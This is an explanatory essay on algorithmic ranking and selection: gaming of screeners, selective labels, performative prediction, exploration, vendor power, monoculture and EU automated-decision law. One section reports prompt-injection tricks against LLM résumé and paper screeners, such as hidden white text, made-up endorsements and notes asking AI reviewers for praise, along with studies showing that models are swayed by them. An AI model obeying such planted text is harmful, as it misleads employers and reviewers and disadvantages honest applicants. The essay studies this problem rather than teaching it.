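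When applications take less effort to write, people also submit more of them. Employers on Freelancer.com went from considering about 12 proposals per job to about 17, but the share of proposals they considered fell by about 14 percentage points. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications in 2025, which many people attribute to generative AI.

For the hiring manager, a 45% rise would turn 1,000 applications into 1,450. If all the extra applicants were ordinary, a ranker that gets 96% of pairings right would put about 14 of the 20 outstanding applicants on her list instead of 15, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. If polished writing made applications harder to tell apart and the ranker got only 92% right, her list would include only 12 of the 20, even with the original 1,000 applications. The loss of accuracy could therefore hurt her more than the extra volume, although the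 volume would also make it harder for her to manage without a ranker.

### Text meant only for the software

Some applicants add text to their resumes that screening software processes but people are unlikely to notice, such as white letters on a white page. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that, among similar candidates, adding self-promotion without new qualifications raised rankings when few candidates did it but not when many did. A shortlist has a fixed number of places, so applicants gain no advantage over each other when they all use the same trick.

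Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether irrelevant claims can outweigh better qualifications. In their hiring test, the best candidate met three criteria and the others met two. The researchers then added a claim to one of the weaker candidates, such as a made-up endorsement from an executive. The models often chose that candidate, though they could identify the best one without the added claim. The researchers deliberately kept the candidates close, so the results apply best to near-ties.

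Models showed similar weaknesses when they chose among academic papers. In practice, some researchers have hidden notes in their manuscripts asking any AI reviewer for a favorable report, as Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025. A reviewer who has secretly handed the work to a chatbot may pass on its review without knowing why it is so positive.

### Gaming inside organizations

Employees also learn what gets attention. In the complaints office with one investigator, staff who want an ordinary complaint settled can save weeks by calling it urgent. The queue formula shows how the waits, in working days, change as more of them do this:

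| Ordinary complaints marked urgent | Wait if marked urgent (days) | Wait if marked ordinary (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 | 34.5 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 63.3 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 190 |
| All | 19 | none left |

Each false "urgent" label lengthens the wait for staff who still label honestly, which gives them more reason to stop. Once everyone marks everything urgent, the office is back to first come, first served, and a real emergency waits 19 days instead of 1.7.

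In medicine, upcoding means recording a case as more serious than it is, usually to charge more for it. It can also move a patient up a queue. After a scandal broke in 2012, reviewers found that several German transplant centers had misreported data in ways that moved their patients up the waiting list for livers. A doctor who does this helps a patient she knows at the expense of a stranger at another hospital.

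People can adapt their reports to management in the same way. Suppose a manager notices that the chief executive's AI briefing nearly always includes items that mention legal risk. He starts claiming legal risk in his reports of late furniture deliveries, and his colleagues copy him. An engineer who reports a cracking part in plain language then has more competition for a place in the briefing. People can also have an incentive to play down risk, as at Meta, where product teams' answers to a questionnaire help determine whether a person reviews their work.

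### Making a ranking harder to game

Many organizations keep their scoring rules secret. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines how people respond to a rule they have only partly worked out. Suppose an employer sets a cut-off of 80 to allow for inflated scores but doesn't announce it. A qualified applicant at 74 hears from friends that 78 is enough, raises her score to 78, and fails. If she had known the rule, she would have raised her score to 80 and passed.

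In experiments with loan data, keeping the lender's decision rule secret could do the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. Secrecy often made the lender's decisions less accurate too, because the lender could no longer predict how applicants would respond, though accuracy improved in some cases. Secrecy also offers less protection when the ranker is a commercial language model, since applicants can test drafts on the same model.

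Checking claims is often a better answer because it penalizes the people who misstate something. Suppose the employer keeps the cut-off at 70, verifies one in five of the people it accepts, and can impose a loss of 20 on anyone it catches. The expected penalty for inflating a score is then 4, so only people with a true score of 64 or more find it worthwhile. If the employer checked half of the people it accepts, nobody would. Qualified applicants lose nothing at either rate of checking, provided the checks are accurate.

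Checking works for facts such as employment dates or whether a complaint was urgent. Hidden text is also fairly easy to catch, since software can compare the words in a file with those visible on the page. Establishing who wrote a letter is much harder, and Cui and colleagues call current detection tools error-prone. If 300 applicants wrote their own letters and a detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, an employer that rejected everyone flagged would turn away 15 honest people and still know little about the ability of the rest.

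Another approach is to ask applicants for something that takes effort. This reveals ability only if the task is easier for able people, as writing a good proposal seems to have been. An application fee doesn't reveal ability, and it is hardest on applicants with little money. A work sample or an interview is more informative, but people may drop out. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to micro1's AI interview never finished it. Freelancer.com limits workers' monthly bids, which gives them a reason to choose jobs carefully, though it sells higher limits to paying members.

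An organization can also replace a sharp cut-off with a lottery. Suppose the chance of passing rises by five percentage points for each point between 60 and 80. An extra point then adds 0.5 to an applicant's expected gain but takes effort worth 1, so nobody inflates a score. With one applicant at each whole score, the employer would accept about two unqualified people and reject about three qualified ones. Those mistakes may be acceptable for jobs where many applicants are nearly tied, but not for a queue of possible cancer cases. The employer would also have to stop people from entering the lottery more than once.

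### Telling people how the ranking works

People have good reasons to want to know how an organization ranks them, and in some cases the law gives them a right to an explanation. But the information that helps an honest applicant present her case also helps another applicant fake one.

How serious this is depends on what the score measures. A hospital can announce that it requires a nursing license because the easiest way to meet the requirement is to get one. If a school announced that it was counting books, it would soon have to stop, because people could get more books just to raise the count. An organization that would be embarrassed or exploited if people learned its criteria might do better to change them, though dropping a useful clue may reduce accuracy. It can also explain the criteria without publishing exact weights, and show the full rule to an auditor.

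Secrecy also favors applicants with a friend at the company or a paid coach, who will learn more about the ranking rule than the others. Those who know least may leave out facts that would have helped them. Suppose a housing office gives priority to tenants who have no heating and a baby at home. Of 100 tenants without heating, 20 have a baby, but only eight think to mention it. If the office publishes the rule, all 20 will probably mention the baby, and perhaps five others will invent one. The repair crew will find out about those five when it arrives, but without the published rule, 12 families with babies would have waited in the ordinary queue.

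## How a ranker learns from choices it has already shaped

Even if every applicant wrote an honest resume, the hiring manager's ranker would learn from a distorted record, because its earlier choices largely determine which results the employer sees.

### One turn of the loop

The ranker chooses the fifty applications the manager reads, and from those she interviews twelve people and hires five. A year later, the employer knows how the twelve did in their interviews and how the five did in the job, but it has learned nothing about the other 988 applicants. The vendor trains the next version on this record, and that version ranks the next thousand applications.

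The vendor has to decide what to do about the 988. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe two common shortcuts. Some vendors train the model to predict whom recruiters chose to interview, because that outcome is known for every applicant. Others train it to predict who was hired and count everyone without an interview as a failure. Both shortcuts confuse a recruiter's choice with the quality of that choice. The second also records people whose applications nobody read as people the employer rejected.

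A vendor can avoid this by training only on people who had interviews, but the model then has little or no data on the kinds of people the employer seldom interviews.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave this difficulty its usual name in machine learning, the selective-labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have one. Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also works through. Courts use software to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released, so the case has no label.

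Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect have the disease, so a model checked only on tested patients can look better or worse than it would if checked on all patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from lending, financial auditing, child welfare and content moderation.

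Suppose the employer receives applications from accountants and from people changing careers, and 60% of each group would pass an interview. So far it has interviewed 100 accountants, of whom 60 passed, and five career changers, of whom one passed. With a true pass rate of 60%, there is about a 9% chance that at most one of five would pass. The ranker now estimates that 60% of accountants and 20% of career changers would pass, so it fills the list with accountants. After ten more years at twelve interviews a year, the record covers 220 accountants and the same five career changers.

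The employer would see no sign of a mistake, because the ranker predicts that about 60% of the people it recommends will pass, and about 60% do. Its estimate for career changers is wrong by 40 percentage points, but no new results can reveal the error.

A ranker that learns only from its own choices tends to discover which candidates it has overrated but not which it has underrated. If all five career changers had passed, which had about an 8% chance of happening, the ranker would have put career changers at the top of the list. If it had then selected twenty more for interviews and they had passed at the true rate, its estimate would have fallen from 100% to about 68%.

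Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the people in it who resemble those left out. The employer can't do this if it has interviewed no career changers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They propose filling in some of the missing labels with experts' judgments where the experts consistently agree. In the simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, this gave the best results in every case except the one where the method is known to fail. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and an employer whose recruiters all dislike career changers would learn nothing from their agreement.

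The problem is even harder if the decision-maker saw something missing from the data, such as a defendant's behavior in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers may then be able to work out only a range for how well an algorithm would do, unless they make further assumptions.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A ranker can also change the outcomes themselves. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

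Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate. For every ten percentage points of predicted risk, the bank raises the rate enough to make another 2% of the group default. A model trained on loans at the lowest rate predicts 8%, so the bank raises the rate and 9.6% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 9.6%, and 9.92% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%.

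Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, where a model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining gives back the same model. At the stable point the bank's prediction is exactly right, yet two of every ten defaults happen because the bank acted on that prediction. The employer's ranker is stable in much the same sense, since retraining it on interviews with accountants keeps accountants at the top.

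A stable model need not have the smallest error either. In one example, Perdomo and colleagues measure error by squaring the gap between the prediction and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The bank's stable model has an average error of 0.090. A model that predicted no risk would lead the bank to charge its lowest rate, and 8% of borrowers would default. That model would underestimate the default rate by eight percentage points, but its average error would be lower, at 0.080.

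Choosing the model with the smallest error can also do harm. Perdomo and colleagues imagine a coin whose probability of heads exceeds one half by μ, plus ε times the excess the model predicts. The stable model predicts an excess of μ/(1 − ε), and the model with the smallest error predicts μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time and is right. The other model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads 77% of the time. Its error is still smaller because its exaggerated prediction makes heads more common, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If heads meant default, the model with the smaller error would cause more defaults.

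Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the error measure has a suitable shape. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. A traffic app that predicts a clear road may send enough drivers there to block it, then predict a jam and send drivers elsewhere, which clears the road again.

Their framework compares models with one another but not with using no model, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out. The bank would need to compare its model with using no model to discover the two extra defaults. Checking predictions against recent outcomes can't replace that comparison because, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a model that shapes outcomes can still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish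 from the actual outcomes.

Selective labels and performative effects can occur together. Allegheny County's score was based on the risk that a child would enter foster care. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that agencies observe this outcome only for cases they choose to investigate. Once workers had the score, they investigated more of the high-risk cases, so some children may have entered foster care partly because the score predicted that they would. The studies described earlier did not measure this effect.

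### Interviewing people to learn about them

An employer can break the loop by interviewing some people partly to find out how they do. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means choosing the people who already look best. Li and colleagues built a resume screener that does both. It adds a bonus to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired, and the bonus is larger for applicants who are less like the people already in the training data.

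A simplified version of the bonus, 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of similar past cases, shows how this would work for the accountants and career changers:

| Group | Past interviews | Estimated chance of passing | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountants | 100 | 60% | 20 | 80 |
| Career changers | 5 | 20% | 88 | 108 |

The score only sets the order, so it can exceed 100. The ranker now recommends career changers. If four of the next six pass, the estimate rises to 45%, the score is still about 105, and the ranker keeps recommending them. If only one passes, the score falls to 77 and the ranker returns to accountants. The employer would then have two or three fewer passes than if it had interviewed six accountants, but better evidence for its low opinion of career changers.

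Li and colleagues tested their version on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs such as consulting and data science. They trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had each model select the same number of interviewees as the recruiters did from later applicants. About 13% of those applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share of interviewees hired |
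| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without a bonus | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Model with a bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models did much better than the recruiters at picking people the company would hire, but only the one with the bonus selected more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. A model with quotas matching the applicant pool instead of the bonus did no better than the recruiters, with about 10% hired. Li and colleagues think this is because the quotas forced it to choose a set number from each group in every small batch, however strong that batch was.

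The hiring rates for the models are estimates because Li and colleagues faced selective labels too. They knew the result only for people the recruiters had interviewed, and they estimated the rest by giving more weight to interviewees who resembled the models' choices. This works if the recruiters had no important information that the data lacked. The recruiters probably had little such information, since they never met applicants at this stage and saw mostly standardized fields. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people whom stricter recruiters chose to interview were no more likely to be hired than those whom lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting quality that the data missed.

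The study is weaker evidence that exploration helped the model learn. Li and colleagues found no sign that either model learned during the 16 months of real data, when each could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. The models did learn in simulations where the researchers made one group of applicants steadily better. The model with the exploration bonus learned this sooner, and the other caught up slowly. Hiring decisions also reflect the managers' tastes, and only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings, too few to show whether the models would have found better workers.

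### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a more direct way to fill in missing outcomes. It learns how much tax someone underreported only if it audits them, and it audits about one return in 200. Most audits are of returns that its rules or models flag as suspicious, but about 2% are part of a research program that checks a stratified random sample of returns almost line by line.

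*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined nearly 72,000 of these random audits with data on about 148 million returns for 2014. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The result is a range because the IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. Returns from other years between 2010 and 2018 gave similar results.

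Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The selection of these returns is largely automated and doesn't use race. The random audits let Elzayn and colleagues test what other ways of ranking these claimants would have done, because they showed what was wrong with returns the usual selection would have passed over. Each simulated ranker audits 1.45% of claimants, about the actual rate:

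| How the ranker orders claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By actual overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. The IRS describes its main selection program for these returns as a search for wrongly claimed credits, and those errors often concern which children a taxpayer may claim. Black claimants make these errors more often, possibly because they marry at lower rates and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The people who hide the most tax usually underreport business income, and few of them are Black.

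Prediction errors add to the gap. Ranking by predicted overclaiming produces a larger gap than ranking by actual overclaiming. Some of the records used in selection are also less complete for Black taxpayers. For example, the birth certificates of the children they claim are more likely to lack information about the father.

Random audits therefore showed what the IRS would find under each target, but the IRS still had to choose one. It spends about $370 to audit a return with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other return from these claimants. Switching the target to total underreporting would raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3% to 93% and the average cost from about $33 to $345. Simulated audits under that target also found about $4,200 more underreporting each, so the switch would more than pay for itself. However, an agency with a fixed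 number of trained examiners might have to do fewer audits at first.

### Who pays for exploration

The effort exploration takes depends on the outcome an employer wants to learn. The hiring manager can read a discarded application in six minutes, and an employer that reads a random sample of them (an elusion sample) can estimate how many good ones it missed. But reading an application gives her only an opinion of the applicant. She has to interview him to learn whether he would pass the interview, and hire him to learn whether he would do the job well.

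Choosing cases at random gives the ranker the cleanest evidence, but it often wastes the most places. Suppose the manager gives two of her fifty places to people drawn at random from the 950 below the cut-off, eight of whom are outstanding. She would meet one of the eight about once in sixty vacancies. An uncertainty bonus wastes fewer places because it favors applicants whose scores are uncertain, but it can still miss someone to whom the ranker wrongly gives a low score with high confidence.

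Li and colleagues' estimates suggest that, to make 100 hires, the company would need about 313 interviews using the model without a bonus and 370 using the one with it. The 57 extra interviews would take skilled employees away from other work, but both totals are well below the roughly 1,000 interviews the recruiters needed.

Applicants share the burden of exploration. Those the ranker explores get an interview they wouldn't otherwise have had, though some spend a day preparing for one they were unlikely to pass. The people they displace lose an interview, usually without knowing it. The benefit goes mostly to later applicants like those explored, and to the employer if it is still hiring by then.

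The IRS's random audit program picks roughly one return in 10,000 each year, and those taxpayers have to document almost everything they reported, even if they made no mistakes. The ordinary audits it could help to improve can be harder on the people selected. In about two-thirds of audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants, the IRS holds the refund until the audit ends. Claimants who don't reply usually lose what they claimed.

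Some organizations can't reasonably both select and skip cases at random. A hospital shouldn't leave a suspicious scan unread to see what happens, and a court shouldn't jail a random defendant. Such organizations can sometimes learn from differences that already exist, such as those between strict and lenient judges, as Li and colleagues did with recruiters. An agency can also add random checks without dropping any of its usual ones, but this still burdens the people it checks. Allegheny doesn't investigate roughly 8,000 of the calls its hotline gets each year. Checking a random 1% of those would mean investigating about 80 more families a year, most of whom would probably have done nothing wrong.

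## Who holds the power: vendors, employers, managers or the system

An employer that wants to interview some career changers has to change how its ranker works, and it may be unclear who can do that. The manager who would interview them can't, and although the recruiting department could ask for a new setting, the vendor might have to build it first. A practical way to find out who holds agenda-setting power is to ask who could have changed which applicants the manager saw, and whether they knew they could.

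### What each party controls

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how one vendor and its clients divided the choices involved in screening applicants. It uses four years of records from pymetrics, whose software screened about 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in the pymetrics database. By default, it recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

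The vendor chose the games, the comparison group and the usual threshold. The employer influenced the score mainly by choosing which of its staff to use as examples. It could also choose how results appeared, and some clients asked for a separate "highly recommend" label or five tiers. On average, a position drew 2,404 applications and the model recommended 58%. Reading those 1,400 or so at six minutes each would take 140 hours, so many employers probably cut the list again.

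The line manager controls only how far down the list she reads and whom she interviews from it.

Suppose an applicant scores 78 and the cut-off is 80. The vendor could release an update that gives less weight to unbroken employment, which would raise her score to 81. The employer could lower the cut-off to 75. Either change would put her on the list, so both have power over her outcome, and that power can't sensibly be divided into shares that add up to 100%. But the vendor doesn't know whether she would do the job well, the employer may never have looked at applicants who scored below 80, and the manager who would have hired her has never heard of her.

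In the pymetrics data, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants, a gap too small to cause concern under US guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the gap was large enough to draw scrutiny in about 11% of the positions with enough data. Pymetrics could have made the same check, and an employer could have checked its own positions. But employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race.

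### Whether the system itself can hold power

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), who wrote that the behavior of such software is "in the control of the humans that design them." Chan and colleagues think this overlooks systems that receive a goal without instructions for reaching it. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases when people specify the task loosely, when the system acts without a person in between, when it pursues a measurable goal, and when it plans ahead. On this account, a resume ranker has little agency, since it plans nothing and a person acts on its output, while an assistant that answers some of an executive's mail and files the rest has more.

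The philosopher Seth Lazar proposes in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. Software that applies fixed rules does not meet these conditions, and the power belongs to whoever put the rules in place. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), his main example of a system with its own power is the large language model, which developers train on written principles that overlap and conflict, leaving most of the interpretation to the model. Lazar adds that such systems are always tools of somebody's power as well, and that having power does not make them morally responsible.

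Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go furthest, arguing in *The Digital Gorilla* that some advanced AI systems now function as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their examples include software that screens job applicants.

Lazar's own account is more cautious about decision aids. He treats a tool that helps officials allocate housing or visas as a way for the officials, or their organization, to exercise power. On that reading, the employer holds the power behind a resume score. Email filters are closer to the systems he has in mind, because they stand between people communicating with each other. His argument fits an inbox assistant that leaves an engineer's warning out of a briefing better than it fits a resume ranker.

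Unpredictability alone can't give a system power. An employer that drew fifty names from a hat could neither foresee nor control the result, but nobody would say the hat had power over the applicants. Unlike the hat, a ranker may favor the same kind of person every time without anyone having chosen that, as the language models that preferred resumes praising AI did. Nobody really controls such a pattern until somebody notices it. Once the employer finds it and keeps using the ranker, the pattern becomes the employer's choice.

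This could give employers a reason not to look. Chan and colleagues reject that excuse, arguing that calling a system agentic takes no responsibility away from people. They draw a comparison with an employer that is liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm.

### A fourth face of power

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI adds a fourth face of power to the three that political scientists already recognized. They call it pre-emptive power, which works by predicting what is likely to happen and shaping the outcome in advance. It appears in the order of queues and dashboards, and in thresholds that trigger a response automatically. They argue that a forecast that only appears in a report has little power until an organization connects it to an alert, a queue or an automatic action.

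Most of this is the second face of power, done faster. A queue that keeps a complaint from an investigator produces a nondecision whether a clerk or a model sorted it. The idea is more useful for systems that act before there is a matter to decide. Suppose a retailer's software predicts which customers are about to complain about a faulty heater and sends them vouchers. Complaints fall, and the manager who could have recalled the heater never learns of the fault. Nobody has kept a complaint off her agenda, because the vouchers prevented the complaints from being made. The software can do this for every customer, while a shop assistant could do it for only a few.

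Tumin and Edelmann locate this power in the whole arrangement of people, software and rules, which makes it hard to say who holds it. They suggest asking who set the system's objective, who chose its data, who set the thresholds and who designed the override. These questions can be answered by naming people, but according to *AI Power at Tempo*, organizations often design and deploy rankings and thresholds without any formal policy review, so there may be no record of who made those choices. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026), an untested proposal by an independent researcher, similarly argues that AI agents shift leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions.

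### Delegation that someone can take back

A skeptic could call this ordinary delegation. A manager who asks an assistant to sort applications also gives up some control to save time, and she can take the job back if she dislikes the results. Organizations have done the same with software. Michigan Medicine paused its sepsis alerts, Poland dropped its profiling of unemployed people, and Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors.

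However, in each of these cases somebody could see the problem and complain. Nurses received too many alerts, and Polish critics could see which profiles people had been given. A hiring manager can't see that a ranker has left out good applicants, so she has no reason to complain. She also can't cancel the vendor's contract herself, and if she persuaded her employer to do it, someone would have to spend a hundred hours reading applications.

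The skeptic's better argument is that the manager would not see all thousand applicants without a ranker. If she had time for fifty and picked them at random, she would find on average one of the 20 outstanding applicants, while the ranker's list contains 12 of them. Software can also widen what leaders see elsewhere. The Consult tool sorted 50,000 responses to the water review, far more than a minister could read. A ranked inbox may show a leader a message that a chief of staff would have held back.

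The studies that Bommasani and colleagues cite have mixed results. In some, employers who followed a hiring algorithm's recommendations found better or less conventional applicants. In another, people who judged applicants with algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who judged without them. Whether a ranker widens the range of applicants a manager considers depends heavily on how it is built, as the difference between resume screeners with and without an exploration bonus showed.

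### When many employers share one vendor

If an employer sorts its applications badly, a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. That helps less if other employers use the same ranker, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), this happens partly because few organizations can afford to build their own systems. HireVue, a hiring software vendor, was serving more than 60% of the Fortune 100 by May 2023. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have argued that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the system is accurate overall. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) suggests that this could also happen when different systems share components, such as training data.

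Suppose the same thousand people apply to three employers, each of which fills five posts from a list of fifty. Every list has a recall of 0.6, as before. The employers hire in turn, their managers recognize outstanding people when they see them, and everyone accepts the first offer.

| | Three independent rankers | One shared ranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding applicants on each list | 12 | 12 |
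| Outstanding applicants on no list | 1.3 on average | 8 |
| People hired | 15 | 15 |
| Outstanding people hired | just under 15 | 12 |

Each employer would measure the same recall in both columns, but with the shared ranker, all three employers read about the same people and nobody reads about the other eight.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture, in which many employers use the same ranking algorithm. They argue that because the number of jobs is fixed, a shared ranker leaves no more people unemployed than separate ones do and only changes who is unemployed. They also doubt that an applicant benefits much from having a person read her application if she still doesn't get the job. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many.

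They take the loss in the fourth row more seriously. Raghavan had earlier studied it with Jon Kleinberg in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which models firms that can use either their own rankings or a more accurate shared one. Each firm can be better off with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the people they hire can be worse on average than if both had used their own. If the shared ranking wrongly puts a weak candidate second, the firm that hires second will always take her, whereas its own ranking would often have put someone else there.

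Hedden and Raghavan think this loss is usually modest, because real rankers already make similar mistakes and a firm can profit by finding people its rivals overlook. A shared ranker could also average the scores of several different rankers. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this averaged ranker did best, separate rankers were close behind, and an ordinary shared ranker did somewhat worse. They acknowledge that an averaged ranker may not be practical to build.

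They find the objection about exploration most compelling. The employer in the earlier example had about a 9% chance of seeing such a low pass rate among its first five career changers. If a vendor trained its ranker on that employer's record and sold it to two others, all three would make the same mistake. If each had interviewed its own five career changers, the chance of all three seeing such low pass rates would have been about one in 1,500. Pooling the 15 interviews would have cut the chance of such a low pass rate to about one in 500, so a shared ranker needn't be much worse than three separate ones if the vendor builds it from everyone's data.

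In pymetrics records from real employers, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation from any of them. If every position had independently turned down the average 42% of applications, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other jobs. In addition, 42 of its models served more than one company.

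The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, and a weak applicant might be rejected everywhere even if every employer judged her independently. They compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, where they found that rejections were close to independent. But that experiment used resumes designed to be about equally appealing, so the firms had little difference in quality to agree about. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

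The researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. But to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, applicants would have to apply for about 25 positions, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

A shared vendor can therefore change what happens to the same applicant at dozens of companies, while each employer can change only its own list. The vendor may also be the only party with the records to see that she keeps failing. Lazar counts concentration, meaning how many people someone has power over, as one of three measures of how much power matters, along with how strongly it affects each person and how much of their life it covers.

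### Losing control by small steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and supporters. As AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Competition discourages holding back, since a firm or state that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. The argument is about where present trends could lead whole societies, but people in a single office could lose control over attention in a similar way.

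Suppose ten people in a complaints office read 200 complaints a day, 20 each. The office buys a ranker, and for a year the staff still read everything, but in a better order. The lowest-ranked quarter rarely contains anything serious, so the office stops reading it and lets two people go. Two years later it reads only the top half, with five people. Then a new director distrusts the ranker and switches it off. She has full authority to do so, but 200 complaints still arrive each day and her staff can read only 100. It may also be that none of them remembers how to pick out the serious ones without a score.

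Each staff cut was reasonable when the office made it, and the ranker only sorted complaints. The skeptic's case is weakest here, because the right to take a job back from the system is less useful once the people who could do that job have left.

Some forces also push the other way. Klarna resumed hiring people, and the director could rebuild her staff if she had the budget. Hedden and Raghavan's point about competition applies here, since an employer that keeps people who can judge unsorted applications might hire good applicants its rivals' rankers miss. That advantage would take time to show, because the employer must first hire the applicants and see how they do, while the savings from a smaller recruiting staff appear in the next budget. A public complaints office usually has no rival, so it may depend on outsiders to notice which complaints it has stopped reading.

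## When the law treats an upstream score as the decision

An applicant who suspects that a ranker excluded her may struggle to hold anyone responsible. The vendor can say that it supplied a score and the employer decided, and the hiring manager can truthfully say that he never rejected her. Laws on discrimination and automated decisions mostly apply to whoever makes a decision, so her case depends largely on whether a score or a cut-off counts as one. Courts and legislators have tried several tests, and they don't all cover the same systems.

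### Strong reliance on a score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. An organization may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents.

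The word "solely" seemed to let organizations avoid the rule easily, since almost any of them can have a person approve the result. A German case tested this. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would tell her only the score and roughly how its scoring worked. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

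In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered a Wiesbaden court's question about whether an upstream score can itself be a decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the CJEU set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The second condition gave little trouble because software clearly produced the score, so the argument was about the first.

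The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It accepted the Wiesbaden court's account that lenders refused people with poor scores "in almost all cases", without measuring this itself. It then ruled, in wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons, that a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

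TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the court was worried about a gap in protection. If the court had found that only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could hardly have explained a calculation it had never seen. As Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the ruling therefore puts Article 22 duties on the credit agency as well as the lender. The court also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organization has to comply even if nobody objects. The case went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

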